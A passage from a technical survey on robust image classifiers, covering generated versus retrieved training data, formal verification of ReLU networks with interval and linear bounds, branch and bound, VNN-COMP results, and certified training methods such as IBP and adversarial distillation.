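Group-robust training minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, so it is another min-max method, with groups in place of pixel changes. CoInD's worst-group accuracy is 9 points higher than group-robust training's and 7.4 points higher than that of the best method on real data, but its overall accuracy is almost 9 points lower than CRM's. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much an error in the rare group matters. Ordinary diffusion samples improved greatly on ordinary training but did worse in the rare group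 than either method designed for the problem, neither of which needs a generator.

The experiment used images of 64 by 64 pixels, with one combination of two attributes missing. The method depends on the attributes being independent. Gaudi and colleagues exclude cases where one attribute influences another, which are common outside such tests. For example, a disease may look different in older patients, and a generator that combined "old" and "diseased" as if they were independent would then produce inaccurate images.

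### Real images against generated ones

Most of these studies compare generated data with no extra data. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, asked whether the generator's own training images would have worked better than the images it generated. Their generator, Stable Diffusion, was trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion captioned images. For each of five recognition tasks, they built one training set by generating images of the required classes and another by searching LAION-2B for real images of the same classes. They then fine-tuned the same pretrained network separately on each set.

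The retrieved images were as good as the generated ones or better on every task. The difference was greatest for identifying aircraft models, the task where generated images helped most. Accuracy was 64.9% before fine-tuning, 68.7% after fine-tuning on 139,000 generated images and 82.7% after fine-tuning on the same number of retrieved ones. Matching the results from 15,000 retrieved images required 500,000 generated ones. Adding generated images to the full retrieved set lowered accuracy, and on ImageNet generated images sometimes made the network worse.

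Geng and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy, not robustness. They used old versions of Stable Diffusion because no other modern text-to-image generator had public training data. But the argument behind their result, that a generator cannot add information its training images lack, doesn't depend on the version. On CIFAR-10, the classifier was already trained on the generator's training images, so there were no further images to retrieve. When a generator was trained on billions of images and a trainer can search them, the trainer should try retrieving relevant images before generating new ones.

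Retrieval is impossible if the collection is private, and it fails if the collection lacks the required pictures. Geng and colleagues suggest that generators may prove most useful for combinations that are rare or absent in their training data. Examples include camouflage on a particular vehicle and blonde women in a dataset that has none.

Unequal training time has also exaggerated the benefit of generated data. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) points out that earlier driving studies often trained on generated data first and then on real data, which doubled the total training. Doubling the real-only baseline's epochs to match made the advantage of generated data negligible. The paper's own method, which edits objects into real driving videos, still improved detection and tracking at several training lengths, with generated samples making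 up less than 2% of the data. A fair comparison therefore needs equal training on real data alone, real plus generated data, and real plus retrieved data.

### Artefacts, blind spots and unforeseen changes

**Artefacts.** Generators leave traces such as blurred edges or unusual brightness, and a network may learn these instead of the object. To isolate the effect, Geng and colleagues added noise to retrieved photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it, which kept the content but introduced the generator's traces. Any amount of this treatment lowered accuracy on aircraft, but it made little difference on ImageNet until the noise was strong. Even heavily treated photographs were better training data than fully generated images, so wrong content also matters. Generated airliners, for example, often had the wrong arrangement of engines or wheels.

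If a model relies on artefacts in generated images, its accuracy on ordinary real images falls as the generated share of its training data grows. Stein and colleagues' detector scored 87.3 on vehicles without camouflage when a quarter of its training images came from Flux, and 28.4 when all of them did. A test on generated images would probably miss this drop because those images contain the same artefacts.

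The problem is worse if only some classes have generated images. Paxton and colleagues trained classifiers on Stable Diffusion images of nine CIFAR-10 classes and real photographs of the tenth, frogs. On real test images, one network's recall for frogs (the share of frogs it recognised) rose by 92 points compared with training on generated images alone. Its precision for frogs (the share of its "frog" answers that were correct) fell by 52 points, and its recall fell for all nine other classes. Paxton and colleagues attributed this to a disturbed balance between the classes. A simpler explanation is that the network had learned to answer "frog" whenever a picture looked real. Adding generated scans only for a rare disease risks the reverse error, in which the network recognises the disease by traces of the generator and misses it in real patients. Recall and precision for each class would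 reveal either error, while overall accuracy might not.

Generated data can also make a detector worse at recognising things that the generator draws poorly. Qwen could draw branches and netting but not multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised military type that is rare in public photographs. Training on Qwen's edits lowered the detector's score on that type from 75.4 to 70.9, while the score on all camouflage rose by 13 points. Stein and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen on 14 pairs of images made from real examples. When the new edits made up half of the training data, the score on multi-spectral camouflage rose to 79.8, but the overall score was 5 points lower than with the best mixture.

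Less specialised subjects have a milder version of the problem. In *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) divided the real images of each class into typical images, which are the nearest neighbour of at least one other image in the class, and less typical ones. Generated images resembled the typical ones more closely, and classifiers already did worse on the less typical ones, so adding generated images without selection may reinforce that weakness. By choosing generated images to match both groups, the team equalled the accuracy of real data with up to 40% fewer generated images. To find a blind spot, testers need separate results for each group or condition, with enough real examples in each, but the groups most likely to have a blind spot often have the fewest examples.

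**Unforeseen changes.** All three procedures require somebody to think of the change first. An engineer chooses which settings to randomize, writes the instruction to add fog, or lists the attributes to combine. A test set built from the same list will show a gain, as ImageNet-R did for Dünkel and colleagues, but it does not measure performance under changes that nobody listed. One partial check is to leave a whole kind of change out of training and test on it, for example by training on generated fog and rain and testing on real snow.

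The black bars came close to such a test, since they do not resemble any real camouflage. With bars on a quarter of the training images, the detector's score rose by 4.5 points on foliage and 8.1 on netting, both of which hide parts of a vehicle. Multi-spectral camouflage alters the surface but leaves the outline visible. On this type, the score fell by 4.2 points with bars on a quarter of the images and rose by 1.9 points with bars on half, which is less than the variation between training runs. Training on one kind of change helped with others that hide the same cues, but the evidence that it helped with a different kind is weak.

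## Proving that a trained network is robust

Testing cannot rule out failures that nobody has found, so a verifier reasons from the network's weights instead, one input at a time. Take an image x with label y, and let f_i(x) be the score that the network gives to label i. The margin is the right label's lead over its closest rival, and the verifier's problem is to find the smallest margin within the perturbation radius:

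$$m^* = \min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\;\Big(f_y(x') - \max_{i\neq y} f_i(x')\Big)$$

If m* is positive, no permitted change to the image alters the network's answer, and the verifier certifies the image. If m* is negative, the input where the minimum occurs is an adversarial example. Verifiers usually compare the right label with one wrong label at a time, which splits the problem for a CIFAR-10 image into nine smaller ones.

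Given enough time, a complete verifier determines the sign of m* and so always produces a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier is much faster but computes only a lower bound on m*. A positive bound proves that the image is safe, while a negative bound is inconclusive. Both kinds of verifier should be sound, meaning that they never certify an input that a permitted change can make the network misclassify, although rounding errors and bugs can cause them to do so.

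Since one valid proof is enough to certify an image, several verifiers can be run in sequence. Maleki and Adibi (*Cascading Robustness Verification*, 2026) ran a fast incomplete verifier on images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, then ran a slower, tighter one only on the images the first had failed to certify. This took 72 minutes, compared with 156 for the slow verifier alone. It also certified 36% of the images instead of 22%, because the slow verifier often failed to converge on images that the fast one could certify.

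### Why exact verification is hard

Most work on verification concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU takes a weighted sum z of its inputs and returns max(0, z). When z is positive, the ReLU is active and returns z. Otherwise it is inactive and returns zero. If a verifier fixes the state of every ReLU, the whole network becomes a linear function, and linear programming finds its minimum quickly. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 small networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, and so up to about 10⁹⁰ combinations.

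Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a given property is NP-complete. This means that a proposed violation is easy to check by running the network on it once, but a method that always found violations quickly would also quickly solve many famously hard problems. One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy every clause in a list, with clauses such as "A or not B or C".

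A translation from 3-SAT into a network shows why verification is hard in the worst case. Each input lies between 0 and 1, with 0 for false and 1 for true. For the clause "A or not B or C", the unit ReLU(B − A − C) equals 1 when A and C are false and B is true, which is the only assignment that breaks the clause, and 0 for every other assignment. Adding up one such unit per clause counts the broken clauses. Inputs such as 0.5 could make this sum zero without representing true or false. But ReLU(A) − ReLU(2A − 1) is zero only when A is exactly 0 or 1, so a second sum, with one such term per input, detects them. Both sums can be zero at once exactly when all the clauses can hold together. No known method for 3-SAT avoids exponential time in the worst case.

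Verification need not take as long as the worst case. As *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains, a general-purpose solver may go through every combination of ReLU states, whereas Reluplex, the algorithm of Katz and colleagues, puts off splitting a ReLU into its two cases for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method for linear programs by letting some ReLUs temporarily hold impossible values and then repairing them. Katz and colleagues used it to prove, for example, that the network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. But Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that Reluplex can take several hours to find the smallest harmful change to a single input of a network with 300 ReLUs.

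### Interval bounds, worked by hand

The cheapest incomplete verifier is interval bound propagation (IBP). It computes a lowest and highest possible value for each unit, one layer at a time. If a layer's inputs have midpoints c and half-widths r, and the layer has weights W and offsets b, its sums lie between

$$Wc + b - |W|\,r \quad\text{and}\quad Wc + b + |W|\,r$$

where |W| has every weight made positive. Applying the ReLU to both ends gives the intervals for the next layer.

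Suppose that a tiny network has two inputs and the margin

$$m(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2) - 0.5$$

At x = (0.6, 0.4), the margin is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3. With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, the intervals are as follows.

1. x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and x₁ − x₂ between 0 and 0.4. Neither sum can be negative, so the ReLUs change nothing.
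3. The lowest margin these intervals allow is 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1.

The input is safe, but the negative bound proves nothing either way. The first term reaches 0.8 only when x₁ = 0.5, and the second reaches 0.4 only when x₁ = 0.7, so the two extremes cannot occur together. Interval bound propagation (IBP) combines them anyway because it keeps only the range of each unit and discards the information that both units depend on x₁.

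Linear bound propagation represents each unit as a formula in the inputs. Both ReLUs are active throughout the permitted range, so the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 = 2x₂ − 0.5. The x₁ terms cancel, and the smallest value, at x₂ = 0.3, is 0.1. This is the true minimum, and because it is positive, it certifies the input. For any linear function a·x + c, the minimum within ℓ∞ distance ε of x is a·x + c − ε·Σ|aᵢ|, so finding it takes almost no computation even with thousands of inputs.

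### Undecided units

The calculation was exact because the state of each ReLU was known. With a larger radius, some sums can be either positive or negative, and there the verifier needs a relaxation. If an undecided unit's sum z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output y satisfies

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

On a graph of y against z, these three lines form a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the bent line of the ReLU.

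*Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) shows how the triangle relates to exact verification. A mixed-integer program can describe a ReLU exactly, using a variable a that must be 0 or 1 and the conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ z − l·(1 − a). These conditions force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. If a may take any value from 0 to 1, the conditions describe exactly the triangle. The problem then becomes a linear program, which a computer can solve in reasonable time.

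Even a linear program is slow when a network has many thousands of units, so the fastest methods use one line above each ReLU and one below. The upper line is the sloping edge of the triangle. The lower line can be y = αz for any α between 0 and 1. The verifier starts from the margin and works back through the layers, replacing each ReLU with whichever of its two lines keeps the result a lower bound, until only the inputs remain. CROWN does this with fixed slopes. Its successor, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that bound propagation of this kind scales to networks with millions of neurons.

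In the small example, a radius of 0.14 lets x₁ − x₂ range from −0.08 to 0.48, so the second ReLU becomes undecided. Its upper line is (6/7)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.08). Substituting this into the margin gives a lower bound of −0.02, reached at x₁ = 0.46 and x₂ = 0.26. The true minimum is 0.02, so the network is robust at this radius, but the relaxation is slightly too loose to prove it.

### Branch and bound

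Branch and bound turns the relaxation into a complete verifier by splitting the undecided units one by one. The best-known program of this type, α,β-CROWN, combines α-CROWN with a way to use what each split reveals. In outline, such a verifier works like this:

1. Look for a counterexample with an attack such as PGD. If there is one, stop.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin by linear bound propagation. If it is positive, certify the input and stop.
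3. Choose an undecided ReLU and make two subproblems, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0. The unit is linear in each.
4. Compute a bound for each subproblem, and discard those where it is positive.
5. Go on splitting the rest until none are left, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

In the example with a radius of 0.14, a single split is enough. If the second ReLU is active, the margin is 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.02. If it is inactive, the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.22. Both bounds are positive, so the input is safe.

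| Method | Bound at radius 0.10 | Bound at radius 0.14 | Certifies radii below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.10 | −0.26 | 0.075 |
| Linear bounds | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.133 |
| Linear bounds and one split | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.150 |

At a radius of 0.2 the input really is unsafe: setting x₂ to 0.2 gives a margin of −0.1 for any permitted x₁.

The β in the name is a multiplier for the condition that a split adds. In the inactive case, x₁ − x₂ is at most zero, so adding β(x₁ − x₂) to the margin, with β ≥ 0, cannot raise it, and so the minimum of the new expression is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1, the expression is 2x₁ − 0.5, and the bound rises from 0.22 to 0.42. The improvement isn't needed here, but in a large network a similar one can avoid many further splits.

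*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses the same conditions to tighten bounds inside the network. Verifiers had usually computed the ranges of hidden units only once, at the start, because recomputing them after every split took too long. But a split also rules out part of the input region. In the inactive case above, x₁ cannot exceed x₂, so both inputs must lie between 0.46 and 0.54, and every range that depends on them can shrink. Updating the ranges from this smaller box took about 0.3 seconds per subproblem on one network, compared with 10 seconds for a full recomputation. The method is now part of α,β-CROWN and reduces the number of subproblems by up to 96% on some benchmarks.

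A verifier can split the range of an input instead of a ReLU, which works well for networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five. Either way, the number of subproblems can double with each level of splitting, so the method succeeds only if it can discard most of them early.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Better relaxations would reduce the need for splitting, but Salman and colleagues found a limit on how much they can improve while treating each unit separately. They showed that many seemingly different published verifiers replace each nonlinear unit with its own convex region, then minimise the margin exactly or approximately. The tightest such region for a ReLU is the triangle. Some methods instead solve the dual problem, searching for the multipliers that give the highest lower bound. Salman and colleagues proved that the dual has the same optimum, so neither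 approach can give a better bound than the triangle relaxation.

They then measured how tight the optimal relaxation's bounds are, using more than 22 years of processor time on networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The bounds were only slightly better than those from an existing fast method. The smallest harmful changes that PGD found were consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger than the radius that the optimal relaxation could certify. Part of that difference could come from PGD missing smaller harmful changes, but the optimal relaxation also closed little of the gap to exact answers from a mixed-integer solver. Solving the same relaxation faster or more carefully would therefore gain little.

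The triangle bounds can be loose even for two units. Let y₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The largest possible value of y₁ + y₂ is 2. The triangles allow 3 because they bound each unit separately, and at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 each unit can return 1.5 instead of 1. The real units always satisfy y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + 1, and adding this condition would lower the limit to 2, but no constraint on a single unit and its input sum can express it.

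Several newer methods add conditions of this kind, linking two or more units, and α,β-CROWN derives some from its own splits as it runs. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) introduced a method that gets past the barrier while still handling one unit at a time. It uses the separate inputs to the unit's sum, whereas the triangle uses only the sum. Its fast version beat the strongest possible algorithm subject to the barrier. Branch and bound also gets past the barrier, because every split replaces a triangle with two exact lines.

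Semidefinite programming can also be used to verify networks. It can represent relations between pairs of units and works particularly well for ℓ2 changes. An ordinary verifier encloses the round ℓ2 region in a box. For an input of n numbers, the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the region's edge, or about 55 times as far for a CIFAR-10 image. According to Chiu and colleagues, full semidefinite methods remain impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons. Their method brings a less computationally demanding version into bound propagation and preserves the tilted shape that a region takes on as it passes through a layer's weights. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks without special limits on their sensitivity, it improved certified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods.

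### What verifiers can handle now

The main comparison of verification tools is an annual competition, VNN-COMP, in which the organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer and gets nothing for running out of time. In the main track, α,β-CROWN came first and settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came a close second with 3,108 and gave no wrong answers.

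That total flatters the field, since nearly a third of the questions concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights and 30 inputs. The results for larger or harder networks vary much more:

| Networks | Weights | Inputs that can change | Time limit per question | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
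| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16, for ImageNet | 138 million | 1 pixel to the whole image | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

The original verification queries on ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished. α,β-CROWN now resolves many of them in about two seconds. Much of its success there comes from branching. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs an attack and then α-CROWN without branching, proved only 54 of the 139 properties that hold.

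The VGG-16 result is less impressive than the network's size makes it seem, because there are only 18 questions and some allow changes to only one pixel. The transformers are tiny by current standards, with two or three layers. Their clean accuracies are about 60%, and the radius is only 1/255. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. But the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the main track.

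None of these figures is a certified accuracy, because a correct counterexample counts as much as a proof. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer sets also leave out images that basic bound propagation could certify, so their questions are harder than average.

Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. Liao and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on several networks with different time limits, and three of them show how much depends on training:

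| Network | ReLUs | ℓ∞ radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified, 10 s limit | Certified, 2,000 s limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, five layers of 100 | 500 | 0.026 | 99% | 90% | 33% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 16,634 | 2/255 | 78% | 62% | 34% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10, trained for easy verification | 107,496 | 8/255 | 29% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The last network has over 200 times as many ReLUs as the first, yet the verifier settled every image, taking about 2 seconds on average. On the first two networks, raising the time limit 200-fold let it certify only 7 or 8 percentage points more of the images. To do better on such networks, Liao and colleagues first run α,β-CROWN briefly, then solve many small mixed-integer programs that treat only the most important ReLUs exactly. Across six hard networks, this method left 8% to 15% of images undecided, instead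 of 20% to 58%. It took between 46 and 417 seconds per image on average.

Verification becomes even harder at larger radii because, as Chiu and colleagues explain, the number of undecided units grows rapidly and the relaxation of each becomes looser. De Palma notes that verifiers still cannot certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time, despite steady progress in the algorithms. The alternative is to train networks to be easier to verify.

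That helps a great deal, but exact verification still takes a lot of computation. For the 2026 competition, Kaulen trained six networks with recent methods of this kind and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier failed to settle 2,994 of the 60,000 cases. It did worst on a wide CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 2/255, with 85.37% clean accuracy and 60.28% certified accuracy. It ran out of time on 14.33% of that network's images, which at 1,000 seconds each comes to more than 16 days of computing.

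## Training a network so that its robustness can be proved

Certified training includes the verifier's upper bound on the worst-case loss in the training objective. Nearly all the leading methods compute that bound with interval bound propagation (IBP), the loosest of the common verifiers. IBP's bounds are almost useless on an ordinary network, but training can change the network until they become tight.

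IBP gives a lowest and a highest possible score for every label. The trainer computes the cross-entropy loss from the lowest score for the right label and the highest score for each wrong one. The result is the upper bound, which gradient descent can reduce like any other loss.

To see what this does to the weights, take the two-input network from the previous section and let training adjust the weight a that multiplies x₁:

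$$m(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a x_1+x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a x_1-x_2) - 0.5$$

At a = 1, the input (0.6, 0.4) is robust at a radius of 0.1, but IBP cannot prove it. For a between 3/7 and 1, the interval bound on the margin is 0.1 − 0.2a, so gradient descent lowers a. It stops at a = 3/7, where the second unit can no longer become active.

| | a = 1 | a = 3/7 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on the unaltered input | 0.30 | 0.16 |
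| True worst margin | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Interval bound | −0.10 | 0.01 |

IBP now certifies the input, and its bound is exact. But the true worst-case margin has shrunk to nearly zero, the margin on the unaltered input has halved, and one of the two units is permanently off. Certified training has similar side effects on real networks.

### The IBP recipe

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that minimising the IBP loss from the start gives unstable training. They combined it with the ordinary loss,

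$$L = \kappa\,L_{\text{clean}} + (1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

and changed the settings gradually:

1. Start with ordinary training, at ε = 0 and κ = 1.
2. Slowly raise ε to the target radius and lower κ to 1/2.
3. At the last layer, bound each margin directly instead of bounding two scores and subtracting them, which gives a tighter result.
4. After training, certify the test images with a slower, more exact verifier.

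The target radius in training can be larger than the radius used in testing. For MNIST at a test radius of 0.1, for example, their best network was trained at 0.2.

IBP takes about as much computation as two forward passes. On a small MNIST network, an epoch took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with seven-step adversarial training and two minutes with an earlier certified method that used a tighter relaxation. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP training raised the best certified accuracy of a single network from 21.8% to 32.0%. IBP alone could prove 31.6% of the images robust, so the exact solver added only 0.4 percentage points. At 2/255 the solver added more, raising the figure from 44.1% to 50.0%.

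Later versions needed very long schedules, in one case 2,000 epochs. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, traced part of the problem to the random weights at the start. In a layer with n inputs, the average width of the intervals grows by a factor of

$$\frac{n}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|W|$$

because each input adds its own width times the size of its weight, and the ReLU before it halves the average width. A standard initialisation makes this factor √n/4, which is about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. After a few such layers the bounds are meaningless. Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the factor exactly 1.

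Shi and colleagues also found that IBP training switches off too many units. An inactive unit's interval has no width, which tightens the bounds, but the network loses capacity. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's values to a stable mean and variance. Using it in every layer reduces the problem because it centres the intervals near zero. With these changes and extra penalty terms while ε grew, they reached 35.0% certified accuracy at 8/255 in 160 epochs.

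### Why looser bounds train better networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared five relaxations and found that a tighter one is not necessarily better for training, even though it certifies more images on a given network. They measured tightness on one ordinary MNIST network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, then trained new networks with each relaxation.

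| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified, MNIST at 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox (intervals for undecided ReLUs only) | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (intervals inside, linear bounds at the end) | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ (parallel lines above and below each ReLU) | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

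The loosest relaxation gave the best result on both. Across all the experiments, a tighter relaxation did better only once, by less than a point.

The problem must be in the optimisation. hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network, so it certifies every image that IBP certifies. The best network for hBox is therefore at least as good as the best one for IBP, but gradient descent fails to find it. Jovanović and colleagues propose two reasons for this failure.

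Some bounds jump as the weights change. CROWN bounds an undecided ReLU from below with either y = 0 or y = z, depending on whether the range of the unit's input z extends further below zero or above it. For example, the function ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1, has a true minimum of 1 for any w up to 1. CROWN's lower bound is also 1 while w is between −1 and 0, but when w passes zero, the line switches and the bound drops to about 0. The gradient on either side does not reflect the drop.

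The other reason is sensitivity. The line above an undecided ReLU has slope u/(u − l), so the weights of earlier layers, which determine u and l, appear in a fraction. Each further layer of M units can multiply the degree of the resulting polynomials by up to 3M, and a loss built from them has many poor local optima. By contrast, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear in the weights of any one layer.

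Networks and relaxations differ in many ways, so the comparison alone doesn't establish these causes. A more controlled experiment supports the role of jumps. The team loosened IBP by widening every interval by 1 at each end before each ReLU, and certified accuracy on MNIST fell to 80.0%. They then varied the widening between 0 and 1 in a sawtooth pattern, which makes the bounds at least as tight as constant widening does but introduces jumps. Certified accuracy was 81.8% with few jumps and 57.0% with a thousand times as many. They also tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but removing the jumps usually made the bounds looser or more sensitive, and none of the repaired versions beat IBP.

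Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, approached the paradox from the other side and asked why IBP works so well. They define propagation tightness as the width of the smallest box that contains the network's true outputs, divided by the width of IBP's box. For two layers without ReLUs, the two widths are proportional to

$$|W_2W_1| \quad\text{and}\quad |W_2|\,|W_1|$$

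Only the left side allows positive and negative effects of the same input to cancel before the absolute value is taken. In the two-input example, the tightness is 0.5 at a = 1 and 1 at a = 3/7.

IBP is exact for such a network only if every path from a given input to a given output pushes that output in the same direction. This is so restrictive that, with ten inputs, ten outputs and no weights equal to zero, a designer could freely choose only 19 of the 100 signs that determine whether each input raises or lowers each output. Mao and colleagues found that IBP training brings ReLU networks close to this condition, while methods that don't use IBP hardly increase tightness. They see this as the drawback of IBP training, since a network under such restrictions fits the data less well. They also report that wider networks raise certified accuracy but deeper ones do not, which fits their proof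 that tightness at the start of training falls exponentially with depth.

The two accounts are compatible. Gradient descent has trouble with the tight bounds, but with IBP it can change the network until the loose bounds are good enough.

If jumps are the obstacle, smoothing the loss should help. Balauca and colleagues (2025), whose work De Palma cites, use Gaussian smoothing to train with tight relaxations. Smoothing replaces the loss at weights θ with its average over small random changes to them:

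$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}\big[L(\theta+\sigma z)\big]$$

In the CROWN example, the sudden drop at w = 0 becomes a slope, so the gradient there points towards the better bound. But an accurate average requires computing the bounds for many sets of weights. De Palma still calls IBP the method of choice for training.

### Mixing attacks and bounds

Recent methods keep IBP but reduce its influence by combining it with adversarial training. The simplest is MTL-IBP, from earlier work by De Palma and others:

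$$L_{\text{MTL-IBP}} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

At α = 0 this is adversarial training, which produces networks that verifiers can hardly certify. At α = 1 it is plain IBP training, which produces networks that are easy to verify but inaccurate. For values in between, the loss may be above or below the true worst-case loss, as when an attack loss of 0.47 and an IBP loss of 0.85 give 0.66 at α = 0.5. This does not weaken the certificates, because a verifier proves them after training without using the training loss.

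The best α varies widely. For MTL-IBP, De Palma used 0.5 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 0.004 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 0.002 on TinyImageNet at 1/255. Even a weight of 0.004 can have an effect, presumably because the IBP loss of a network trained mostly against attacks is many times larger than its attack loss.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, tried eight values of α between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet, using a related loss. As α fell, clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply. One practical rule is to lower α until just before certified accuracy starts to fall, as De Palma did on the larger datasets. Finding that point takes a lot of computing, since certifying a single CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 took Melis and colleagues three days. They narrowed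 the search with quicker indicators, such as the share of undecided ReLUs and the share of images that IBP alone can certify. De Palma notes that researchers in this field usually tune such settings on the test images, so the published accuracies are probably a little too high.

SABR finds an adversarial example, draws a small box around it inside the permitted region, and computes the IBP loss over that box alone. Because the starting intervals are narrower, the bounds loosen less from layer to layer, but the loss can miss a worse input outside the box. SABR becomes adversarial training if the box shrinks to a point and IBP if it fills the permitted region. TAPS instead uses IBP for the first layers of the network and an attack for the rest. Its variant STAPS starts from a small box, as SABR does.

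### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Adversarially trained networks have much better clean accuracy than certifiable ones. Two methods from 2026 try to transfer some of that accuracy to certifiable networks by distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. In both, the teacher is an adversarially trained network with fixed weights, usually of the same design as the student.

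De Palma's CC-Dist (February 2026) makes the student imitate the teacher's features, the values that enter the last layer. Let t be the teacher's features on the unaltered image, h(x_adv) the student's features on an attacked one, and h⁻ and h⁺ the lowest and highest student features that IBP allows. CC-Dist forms an interval for each feature,

$$l = (1-\alpha)\,h(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\,h^{-}, \qquad u = (1-\alpha)\,h(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\,h^{+}$$

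and penalises whichever end is further from the teacher:

$$R = \sum_i \max\big\{(l_i-t_i)^2,\;(u_i-t_i)^2\big\}$$

At α = 0 the penalty compares only the attacked features with the teacher's. At α = 1 it is an upper bound on the largest distance that any permitted change could cause. De Palma adds this penalty to a loss called CC-IBP, which closely resembles MTL-IBP but mixes the margins instead of the losses. The penalty's weight is 5 divided by the number of features.

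Over six runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the penalty raised average clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and average certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. On TinyImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 41.3% to 43.9% and certified accuracy from 26.5% to 27.6%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, clean accuracy rose by one percentage point and certified accuracy hardly changed. A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. On TinyImageNet, a teacher of a different design had higher clean accuracy and resisted attacks better, but its student did worse on both clean and certified accuracy.

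AD-CERT (June 2026), the method of Melis and colleagues, is simpler. It takes the MTL-IBP loss and replaces the attack term with the divergence between the teacher's probabilities on the clean image and the student's on the attacked one:

$$L_{\text{AD-CERT}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

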